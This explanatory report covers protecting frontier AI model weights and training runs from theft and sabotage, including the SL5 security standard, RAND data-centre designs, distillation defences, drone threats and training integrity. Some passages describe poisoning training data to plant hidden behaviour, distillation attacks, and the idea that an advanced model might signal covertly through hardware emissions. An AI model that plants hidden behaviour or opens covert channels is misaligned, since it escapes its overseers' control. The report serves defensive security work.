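Outside reviewers could read what Anthropic redacts from its risk reports. The company's policy requires a full external review when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. As of August 2026, Anthropic thought its models were still below that threshold. Even below it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can request an external review of all or part of a report, but that review may stay private. The policy also provides for an outside review about once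 a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its security works. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, has published a review of the automated research section of an earlier risk report, which examined the company's reasoning and did not involve trying to steal its weights.

### The record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026 listed no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Weights have leaked, however, and nobody can recall the files once strangers have copied them. RAND knew of one or two leaks of leading models, depending on how strictly one counts, and cited news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

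An incident in April 2026 involved access to a model but not its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models. For about two weeks, they could query Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access the same day, which it couldn't have done if they had held the weights.

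The clean record is decent evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell or publish what they took, but it is very weak evidence against theft by states. A state that has stolen a model has strong reasons to keep quiet, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its weights. RAND notes that most groups capable of long, sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years.

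### Does distillation make theft pointless?

A common objection is that guarding weights achieves little because rivals catch up anyway. They can distil a model from its answers to users, or wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is true, those companies gained much of what they would have got from stealing the weights just by querying the models.

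Anthropic's own figures give the objection some support. According to rud.is, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves another model at dangerous tasks such as hacking. That is a tiny number of conversations for a popular service, so an attacker can hide among ordinary customers. In one of Anthropic's defences, a smaller model shortens and rewords the remarks Claude makes between steps of a task, because another model can learn how to work from them. Anthropic tested its defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against a determined attacker.

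But someone who steals the weights immediately has every ability of the current model. A distilled model takes time and computing power to train, and because it learns only from the answers its makers collected, it may be weak in areas they didn't ask about.

The gap is widest for unreleased models. Outsiders can't normally distil a model they can't query, and there may not yet be an open-weight model with the same abilities. Anthropic's August document disclosed one such unreleased model, called only "Model 2", and thezvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad. A developer may also be using an unreleased model to build its successors, and a thief could then do the same.

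Better defences against distillation could encourage theft, because someone who can no longer easily copy a model's abilities from its outputs has more reason to steal its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become a more attractive target as it checks customers more strictly and makes its outputs less useful for training.

The objection is therefore strongest against expensive protection for a model that is already public and will soon have open-weight equals, because security there gains a few months at most. It is weak against SL2 and much of SL3, which are worth having for ordinary commercial reasons, and it barely applies to unreleased models. A few months' delay matters a lot if Thiergart is right that weeks could decide the lead once AI speeds up AI research, but much less if progress is slower and several countries stay level.

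### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years ahead could match a rival's performance using about an eighth of the rival's computing power.

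Insights are much harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers and watch for hundreds of gigabytes leaving the building. An insight may be a few lines of code, and it also exists in documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who use it. An employee can accidentally reveal it at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways insights can leak, and the experts they consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could readily exploit people and careless procedures. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

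The main remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for insights to match the five for weights. The first two levels cost little and consist largely of good security habits. The third adds formal rules on who may see what, and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two, staff might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication.

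Protecting insights burdens researchers more than protecting weights to the same level, because they can do a lot of useful work without copying the weights but very little without talking to each other. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret US government programmes would make AI companies too unproductive. A developer that tried it might lose more of its lead by slowing its own research than through occasional leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

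Such a split makes most sense when the likely thief has little computing power. Stolen weights may run on a single server, but training a model with a stolen method takes a large data centre, data and a skilled team. A leading state or a rival developer may have all of these, and it can use a good method in every model it trains afterwards.

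## How would a data centre keep weights from a determined state?

RAND's highest security level, SL5, assumes an attack by about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public. They could spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, using access that their government has built up over decades. Few companies have ever tried to keep out such an attacker. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what it would take to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the group's first answer. It covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. The group updated the document on 4 June, but it is still version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

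Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. It is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design depends on this expectation because a model inside an isolated network can't serve the public.

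### Gaps in the standards companies already use

Developers follow established security standards. By May 2025, Anthropic held SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, both common among technology companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined these standards and several others, including NIST's main security frameworks, and found that none was designed for AI training.

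Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences on traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, in volumes that the usual monitoring tools may not handle, and the accelerator networks have no built-in points for inspecting it. The standards also include too little guidance on protecting checkpoints and, outside classified work, rarely recommend enough protection against signals leaking from equipment. Responding to an intrusion is also harder, because isolating suspect machines can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

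The Foundation for American Innovation recommends keeping the existing standards and writing "overlays", which add or tighten rules for a particular setting. It would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, list weights, checkpoints and training runs as assets that need protection, and protect the systems that manage the cluster most strictly. The SL5 draft is also an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to add. NIST has started similar work, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft includes a gap analysis with basic recommendations.

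### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the SL5 design is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using the protected models. It can include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device doesn't expose the traffic. The cables may cross hundreds of miles of open country, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure such long lines against a state.

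This network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas with the only machines that have direct access to protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its inner workings all happen there. Each enclave has to fit within one physical facility, and no network may directly connect it to another enclave. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

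Only approved code can run in an enclave. Developers test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the accelerators check the signature before running it. This relies on chip features that current products only partly provide. Many researchers normally write and run code interactively, which is not allowed inside the enclave.

The wider network has looser rules. People and AI models can try out code there before it has passed full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. A protected model could, for example, design an experiment inside the enclave and have machines outside run it. This is a sensible compromise, since much of the trial and error in AI research doesn't need the most valuable weights.

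Training data and software still have to come in from outside. They first go to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for poisoned data and inputs designed to manipulate a model. People then review what the tools flag, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. People can't make up the difference by reviewing more, because a model learns from trillions of tokens.

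### Rooms built for secrets

All equipment on the SL5 network, and everywhere staff use it, must be in a "Red Zone". The draft bases these zones on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Any gaps around pipes and cables must be sealed, which is a much bigger job in a liquid-cooled data centre than in an office.

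People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow someone else in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and they escort anyone who hasn't passed the strictest vetting. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside locked containers, as it presumably would be in a running data centre.

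Working electronics emit radio waves and cause small changes in the power supply, and a capable attacker can sometimes learn from these what a machine is processing. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and equipment that smooths out their power supply. Racks that process protected models get their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might be able to communicate by deliberately varying its hardware's emissions.

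It isn't clear how much of this is necessary. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks. A company worried only about stolen weights could also adopt fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that fears sabotage as well. Thiergart and colleagues say the rules may need updating for AI data centres, which seems likely for sites of this size.

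### Slowing the flow of data out

Model weights are very large, so if hardware at the edge of an enclave limits how fast data can leave, even a thief who controls every computer inside can't send the weights out quickly.

A model with one trillion parameters (its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table compares this with the largest K2-Horizon model.

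| Limit on outgoing data | One trillion parameters (2 terabytes) | Largest K2-Horizon model (758 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 7 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 70 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection without a break. The thief can also compress the weights to send less data, so the limit needs a safety margin.

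The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that other controls are needed where it fails. One megabit a second is slow for a network, but it carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A popular public service would need far more, and over time its legitimate answers could easily add up to more data than the weights.

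A company can tighten the limit by sending out less data. It can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one before they leave. A protected model could also send out only the broad plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model in the wider network to fill in the details.

The right speed limit also depends on how long the weights need protection. The draft assumes an attacker who can spend years on an operation, and at one megabit a second that attacker could copy out the larger model in the table in about six months. Making that take five years would require a limit of about 100 kilobits a second. Few models stay at the frontier that long, however, so a developer might settle for a limit that delays the theft until the model has lost most of its value. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number. They want the limit to work even if nobody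 notices the theft, but they also require companies to monitor outgoing traffic and measure its volume. The limit doesn't affect someone carrying a drive out of the building, so stopping them depends on the guarded doors and the two-person rule.

Anthropic has used limits of this kind since May 2025, when it called them preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. They had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to suspicious activity. Anthropic hoped eventually to tighten the limits so much that even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would struggle to take the weights before anyone noticed.

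In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable controls for weights. It claimed only that the limits make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", and none of the controls is meant to stop states. The limits were still on the list in August, according to rud.is.

A newer Anthropic project could eventually help with the same problem. In October 2026, the company reported building a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. It is meant to detect tampering with the outputs, but if a data centre released only answers that passed such a check, a thief would also find it harder to disguise stolen weights as ordinary answers.

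### RAND's design for serving a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, has a narrower scope. It proposes SL5 facilities that would run trained models (inference) but not train them. The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send and receive.

One-way links, called data diodes, are central to protecting the weights. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a detector at the other, so data physically can't travel backwards. An attacker who sends something harmful in through a diode gets no reply along the same line. But the model's answers still have to leave by some route, and a diode doesn't check whether the data passing through it is an answer or part of a stolen model.

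RAND therefore also divides the system into strictly separate parts and formally verifies the rules for passing data between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test, which can check only some of the possible cases. But a verified component can still let weights out if its designers specified the wrong rule.

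*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a related design exercise, which used a method from safety engineering that starts from the losses to avoid instead of a list of known attacks. Comer and Young laid out the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature they could do without, and defined how the remaining parts must behave. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what may physically enter, and very few people on site. It also had to tolerate delays and run only intermittently.

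Those choices rule out most commercial uses, since customers expect an immediate answer at any hour. But Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", because it still has many features that the job doesn't need and that an attacker could exploit.

RAND says that companies or governments could build the facilities it describes today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that their limits on connections, software and physical access make them unsuitable for most other purposes. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so its claim is a judgement about the available technology rather than a report that a finished design has passed a test against a skilled attacker.

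### Why training is harder to protect

A data centre that serves a fixed model can also keep its software fixed. Engineers review the programs once, remove what they don't need, and treat any later change as suspicious. They can also detect changes to the weights by recording a cryptographic fingerprint and regularly checking the weights against it. During training, the weights are supposed to change at every step, so there is no single correct version to compare them with.

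Researchers also change the code as they work, to fix faults, test new methods and adjust settings when a run goes badly. Each change in an enclave needs testing and a signature. Training also takes in trillions of tokens, any of which might be harmful, while a user's question is usually short.

The finished K2-Horizon weights fit in the memory of one server, and a small group of users might need only a few such machines. A room holding a few servers is far easier to shield and guard than a building with hundreds of thousands of accelerators, where hardware fails every day and technicians have to replace it.

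A strict limit on outgoing data suits a training enclave at a single site better than a busy service. A training run needs to send out little more than progress figures until it finishes, whereas a service has to keep sending answers to people outside.

Securing only the place where a model runs can't make up for weak protection during training. If the developer trained the model at a poorly protected site, a state may already have a copy. RAND's design is still useful in that case, because an emergency service needs to know that nobody has altered its model, and an intelligence agency needs to keep its questions secret.

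### What isolation would cost

The most immediate drawback is slower research. Staff inside the SL5 network couldn't look something up on the internet or download a new software package without sending it through the staging area. They would work in windowless rooms without phones, and wait for approval before running new code on a protected model. AI agents doing research would face the same barriers. Even a modest slowdown could eliminate the lead of a company trying to stay a few months ahead of its rivals.

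Nobody has published a good estimate of this slowdown, but Anthropic has begun to measure it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported building a prototype of its main working methods and infrastructure under extreme security, and running workloads in it to test how much productivity would be lost. Anthropic did not focus on matching physical security, so the results will probably miss some of the slowdown from working in a Red Zone.

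A limit on outgoing data would hinder training across several sites even more. Machines normally share results after every step, and these contain roughly one number for each weight, so each exchange between sites is about as large as the model. If the limit made stealing the weights take 185 days, a single uncompressed exchange would take about as long.

Couriers with encrypted drives don't solve this for ordinary training. At one delivery a day and one step per delivery, the 450,000 steps of K2-Horizon's main phase would take more than 1,200 years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites work separately and combine their results once a day. This is more plausible because each site can have the model practise on its own tasks between exchanges, but they accept that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible.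 A developer that follows those rules may have to put all of a run's accelerators in one place, where a single attack can do the most damage.

The third difficulty is lead time. Chip makers have to include security features in a design before manufacturing begins, so a developer needs to ask for them years ahead. It also can't easily add shielding to an existing hall. Some measures, particularly thorough vetting and the strictest protections for research ideas, may also need a government's help, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

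The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which may be too late for the companies it most wants to help. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the current path SL5 probably won't arrive before AI can automate AI research.

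### Would companies accept it, and would it work?

Some people who have done high-security work think companies will never accept this much isolation. They expect a company that asks for the highest security to find it too expensive, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. Anthropic's record partly supports this view. In May 2026, Anthropic said that after early discussions it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It also postponed part of its work on extreme security by several months so that staff could improve ordinary defences first.

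That was a reasonable choice while the ordinary defences still needed work, and Anthropic has since moved some way towards isolation. In October, it said it had started using the controls it had identified and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It is starting with inference, which is easier to isolate.

Other sceptics argue that even full SL5 would fail. A leading state can recruit or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before it arrives and keep trying for years, and the weights must be unencrypted somewhere while the model is running. On this view, no set of measures is likely to protect weights in constant use from a state that badly wants them, and the only safe course is not to create the model.

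This objection is strong against anyone who promises security, but weaker as a reason not to try, because the protection doesn't have to last forever. If a state needs two years and most of a billion dollars to steal a model, the state's own developers may have matched it by then. The state can also afford far fewer operations at that price. The case for SL5 is weakest if the first model able to automate AI research gives its owner a lasting advantage, since even a late theft would then be worth almost any price.

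The Task Force responds to doubts about cost by saying that companies don't have to accept isolation now. It wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it, or within three to six months in the Institute for Security and Technology's version. A developer could design a new building so that it can add shielding later, and ask chip makers for security features today, while its researchers carry on as before. The developer would lose some money if the danger never became serious, but without these preparations it couldn't get a suitable building and chips in six months, however much it spent.

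This is a good argument for preparing early, but it leaves the hardest decision for later. A company would have to switch to slower, isolated work just as its models became most valuable and its rivals were moving fastest. A government could require all the companies in its country to switch together, which would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

Meanwhile, companies can adopt parts of the design separately. Signed code and limits on outgoing data make theft harder even in an ordinary building. If a company claims full SL5, the draft lets its own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that provides any real assurance.

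## What protects a data centre against sabotage?

Most of the SL5 design is meant to keep model weights from being stolen, but a saboteur can harm a developer without stealing anything, by damaging the building and its equipment, disrupting power and cooling through their control systems, or corrupting the training run. Operators usually notice the first two fairly quickly, and they defend against them largely by slowing the attacker down and keeping spares. A corrupted run can go unnoticed until the model is finished, or for much longer.

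### Distance, barriers and spare equipment

Distance helps protect a data centre, and it costs little if a company plans for it early. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), a trade body's guide, tells companies to involve their security staff before they buy land, because a badly chosen site may need expensive protection later. Open ground around a building gives guards time to spot an intruder. Distance from a hostile state also helps, though less than it used to. Antoniuk's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026) reports that some Russian companies were already considering moving data from Moscow to beyond the Urals in 2023. Ukraine has since, however, struck targets deep inside Russia.

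A barrier only delays intruders, so it has to hold for longer than guards take to arrive after someone notices the intruder. The SL5 draft allows guards up to five minutes. If they take that long, everything between the first sensor and the equipment has to delay the intruder for more than five minutes in total. A sensor at the outer fence can therefore add more protection than a stronger door without an alarm, because it alerts the guards earlier.

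Transformers, generators and chillers mostly stand outdoors, where the building's walls don't protect them. They need their own screens and sensors, and enough space between units to stop a fire from spreading. Guards can't arrive in time to stop a shot from beyond the fence, so the operator has to rely on screens and spare equipment.

Two power lines can back each other up only if one event is unlikely to cut both, so they need to come from different substations along different routes. The Security Industry Association recommends several independent feeds as well as backup power. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), some operators are building their own substations. They can guard these substations and choose which spare parts to keep there, but the power still usually arrives over lines they don't own.

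Diesel generators are only a short-term source of power at this scale. A large one produces roughly four kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so a site drawing one gigawatt would burn about 6 million litres a day, or some 200 tanker loads. They are much better suited to shutting the site down safely and keeping alarms and pumps working than to powering weeks of training. Gas turbines can run for longer, provided the pipeline keeps supplying them.

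A spare transformer can save an operator from waiting years for a replacement, provided that it fits and is stored well away from the ones it would replace. An operator that uses the same design at several sites could share one spare between them. Accelerators are too expensive to keep large numbers of them idle as spares. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that these sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia can't easily replace.

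### Who may stop a drone?

An operator can put up nets and metal barriers against drones, as Russia has done around some of its electrical equipment. But Antoniuk cites a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft conceded that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Covering a site of several square kilometres would also take a great deal of work, and nets will not stop a missile.

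Active defence falls mainly to the state, because normally only armed forces have the radar networks and interceptors needed against missiles and large military drones. Even they miss some, so a data centre near a war can't count on doing better than a military base. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 strikes claimed by Iran or its allies that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment.

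Small drones are easier to stop, but doing so can be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that disabling a drone can break US laws against destroying aircraft, and jamming it can break laws on radio communications. Detecting a drone can also raise problems under surveillance law if it involves intercepting the drone's signals.

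The US Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy already have authority to stop drones. But ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reports that, according to the government's rule, federal resources are insufficient for the threat. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed on 18 December 2025, therefore extended the authority to state and local police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes two certificates, one for detecting drones and warning their operators, and one for disabling or destroying the drones. Officers take a two-week residential course for the second. They may act only against a credible threat and in proportion to it, and must notify the aviation regulator within five minutes of switching on a system to stop a drone.

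Contractors can't get either certificate, so a data centre's own guards are not allowed to do this work. Police can get a standing plan, lasting up to a year, for a critical infrastructure site, which would save time in an emergency. But by 1 July 2026, the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies. The police powers expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026). CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked the FCC, the US communications regulator, to reconsider its permission for police jamming because of the risk to ordinary communications.

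A bill in the U.S. Senate finds that private owners of critical infrastructure lack clear authority to detect, track or stop drones in flight. CBS News reports that it would give certain operators this authority at designated sites after federal training and certification. According to Commercial UAV News, the bill singles out nuclear plants, key substations, transformer stations and grid control centres, so a data centre might benefit only through the substation that feeds it. A House version, the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), went to committee in June. Separately, AAAE's *Airport Alert* says the government must report to Congress a year after the SAFER SKIES Act became law, which means this month, on how to extend the powers to infrastructure owners if police can't fully protect their sites.

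In France, approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors may now detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated facilities, according to Defense News' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The French Parliament granted these powers in a military planning law, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026*. Previously only state agents could stop a hostile drone, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. During debate on the bill, another amendment there described the powers as applying if a threat was imminent or if drones were forbidden to fly over the site. Socialist deputies wanted to allow companies only methods that don't physically strike the drone.

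The French approach has a practical advantage, since a drone may arrive within minutes and only the people on site are close enough to respond. But a falling drone can injure somebody, and Defense News found that companies are still unsure who would be liable. Neither country's rules would help a private operator much against the kind of attack that hit Amazon in the Gulf.

### Protecting the controls for power and cooling

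Operational technology is easy to neglect because it isn't the site's main purpose. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that people aren't thinking about it, even though an attacker who controlled it could shut down all the computers.

The first protection is to leave no network path from the internet, the offices or the training cluster to the pumps and switches, so that an intruder in one of those places can't reach them remotely. This isolation is inconvenient for suppliers who want to maintain equipment remotely and for operators who want to save energy by managing everything together. For example, the agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop included a talk by the computer company HPE on AI agents that jointly manage computing, liquid cooling and energy. Such a system needs connections that an isolated network wouldn't have.

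Monitoring pumps and valves should be easier than monitoring the training cluster, because they do much the same thing every day and an unusual command stands out. Some gauges whose readings don't pass through the control system also help, because staff can use them to check whether the screens in the control room are right.

Simple protective devices limit the damage if isolation and monitoring fail. A breaker or pressure valve can act at a fixed limit whatever command the control software sends, and modern processors generally slow down or switch off when they overheat. An attack on the cooling is therefore more likely to delay a developer than to destroy most of its chips, though it could still damage pumps, pipes and some of the computers.

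Manual operation is the last resort, as it was for Ukraine's electricity companies. Staff have to know which valves and switches bring everything to a safe stop, and in what order to use them. Operators also need clean copies of the control software stored offline. Otherwise they may have no software they trust to run the pumps, even if the pumps still work.

### Keeping the training run honest

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers can measure performance. This is convincing for a plainly broken model, but less so for a slightly weakened one, because the developer has no undamaged version to compare it with. Subversion can be harder to find, since the model may behave normally in every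 test.

A developer can check the data, code and checkpoints that go into a training run. For data, it can keep records of where each dataset came from and who changed it. Inspecting a sample isn't enough, because 250 malicious documents could plant hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Banerjee and Aarne. For code, it can require reviews and signatures, as the SL5 draft does. For checkpoints, it can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint at loading with the one from when it was saved. This detects later tampering, but it won't detect corruption that was already in the checkpoint when it was saved.

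Defective chips complicate protection against sabotage. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, while others do lasting damage, and the size of the first deviation does not reliably predict which will happen. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that the cumulative effect of permanent chip defects on the finished model is still not well understood.

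Engineers can catch such errors by screening chips before use, watching the overall training figures for odd jumps, checking selected calculations, or running the same work twice on different machines. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a test that takes little compute and flags suspicious updates to the weights. The system then repeats the most recent training step. The method in *TrainSDC* kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were rare, and it kept training from failing when faults were frequent enough to ruin an unprotected run.

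These methods detect wrong numbers whatever the cause, so they should also catch some sabotage. But their designers had accidents in mind, and an attacker may know which errors the checks can detect.

Repeating part of a run can also help to find the cause of a problem. If the developer restarts from an old checkpoint on other machines, with the same data and code, and the problem disappears, the original hardware probably caused it. If the problem comes back, the data, the code or the checkpoint is a more likely cause. Small differences between the two runs are normal, because the order in which machines add up numbers can change the last digits. Repeating the run doesn't show whether a faulty chip left the factory that way or somebody interfered with it. A fault in one chip is probably an accident, but the same fault in many machines after the same software update would deserve an investigation.

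Restoring a clean checkpoint may not be enough to recover from an intrusion. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious changes to firmware, the built-in software that runs a machine's components, can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The developer therefore has to verify the machines before loading the checkpoint onto them.

There is no accepted scale for rating protection against sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for integrity comparable to RAND's levels for theft, and RAND does not appear to have published one since. The closest thing is *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that sorts weaknesses in AI systems into 31 classes, from training data to deployment, but does not define protection levels. RAND's Erich Devendorf was on the programme of the July workshop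 with a talk called "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", which suggests that more work on this is coming.

Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to put much effort into degrading models at the current level of AI, but expected this to change as AI became central to weapons. They want US intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure by attacking it, and specialist companies to try to poison frontier models. Such tests would be more informative than another checklist, because developers have little evidence of how much their checks would miss.

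### What is common and what it costs

Owners largely decide for themselves how well to protect their data centres, and they publish little about it, so the judgements in this table are rough.

| Measure | How common | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, cameras, backup generators | Ordinary practice | Part of the normal budget |
| Frequent checkpoints | Ordinary practice | Small next to the cost of training |
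| Separate grid feeds | Widely recommended, but hard to arrange for a gigawatt | Depends on the local grid |
| On-site power plants | Fairly common, mainly because grid power is scarce | High, but the plant also supplies everyday power |
| Operator's own substation | Some sites | High; no good public figures |
| Spare large transformers | Probably rare | High, and years of waiting if ordered late |
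| Drone nets and barriers | Rare outside war zones | No good public figures |
| Realistic practice of switching to another site | Rare | Staff time and interrupted work |
| Running training steps twice | Probably rare for whole runs | About double the computing if applied to everything |

Without these figures, it is hard to say how much protection is worth buying. The head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS expects new security demands in Russia to bring a "significant increase in capital expenditures", but gave no number. But some of the rare measures are clearly cheap. Practising a shutdown costs little compared with a site full of accelerators, and repeating one training step in a hundred adds about 1% to the computing bill.

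### Two weeks without power

Suppose an attack on a substation cuts power to a training site for two weeks, halfway through a long run, but doesn't damage the accelerators. The generators start, and staff shut down the equipment in an orderly way. The last checkpoint is safe in on-site storage, with another copy in a distant region.

When power returns, engineers test the cooling, replace parts that failed during the shutdown and load the checkpoint. This restores the model as it was when saved, so the developer repeats only the few training steps run since then. The copy stored at a distant site would preserve the model even if the building burned down.

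The two weeks of computing are still lost, and more checkpoints wouldn't recover them. By Lee's estimate for Microsoft's Atlanta site, that much computing could be enough for about eleven training runs the size of GPT-4's. The developer could continue elsewhere from the distant copy, but only if it had enough suitable accelerators there, which it would have to take from other work. A rival that kept training would gain two weeks on the developer.

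Extra copies of the checkpoint also help a thief, who can choose the worst guarded. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed during the run and a 5% chance of being stolen, a developer with one copy has a 10% chance of losing the model. A second copy cuts this to 1%, but raises the chance of theft from 5% to almost 10%. A third cuts the chance of loss to 0.1% and raises the chance of theft to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The second copy is usually worth having, while each further copy reduces the risk of loss by less than the one before and adds nearly as much risk of theft.

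Slow sabotage spoils the latest checkpoint in every region, so the developer also needs older checkpoints, kept in storage that an intruder in the training cluster can't alter or delete.

Encryption eases the trade-off, because a backup can stay encrypted until someone needs it, with the key stored elsewhere. A thief then has to get both. The key also becomes a target for saboteurs, because a backup that nobody can decrypt is useless. To guard against this, the developer might split the key among five people so that any three can restore it.

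A strict limit on a site's outgoing data slows down backups as much as theft, so the developer would have to send backups out on encrypted drives, perhaps once a week. A fire could then destroy up to a week of training progress, and the developer would have to trust the couriers as well as the people who hold the encryption key.

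## How can operators guard against insiders, suppliers and their own AI agents?

A developer that followed the whole SL5 draft would still give daily access to technicians who replace failed hardware, researchers who work with the weights, lorries that deliver accelerators, and AI agents that write and run code. Guo and Tomlinson warn that firewalls are often inadequate against internal threats, stolen logins and tampered supplies. These threats all use routes that the operator deliberately left open. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which requires every person, device and program to prove its identity and permissions continuously, even inside the network. This limits how far an intruder can get with one stolen password, but it does little against somebody who misuses their own permissions.

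### The Google engineer

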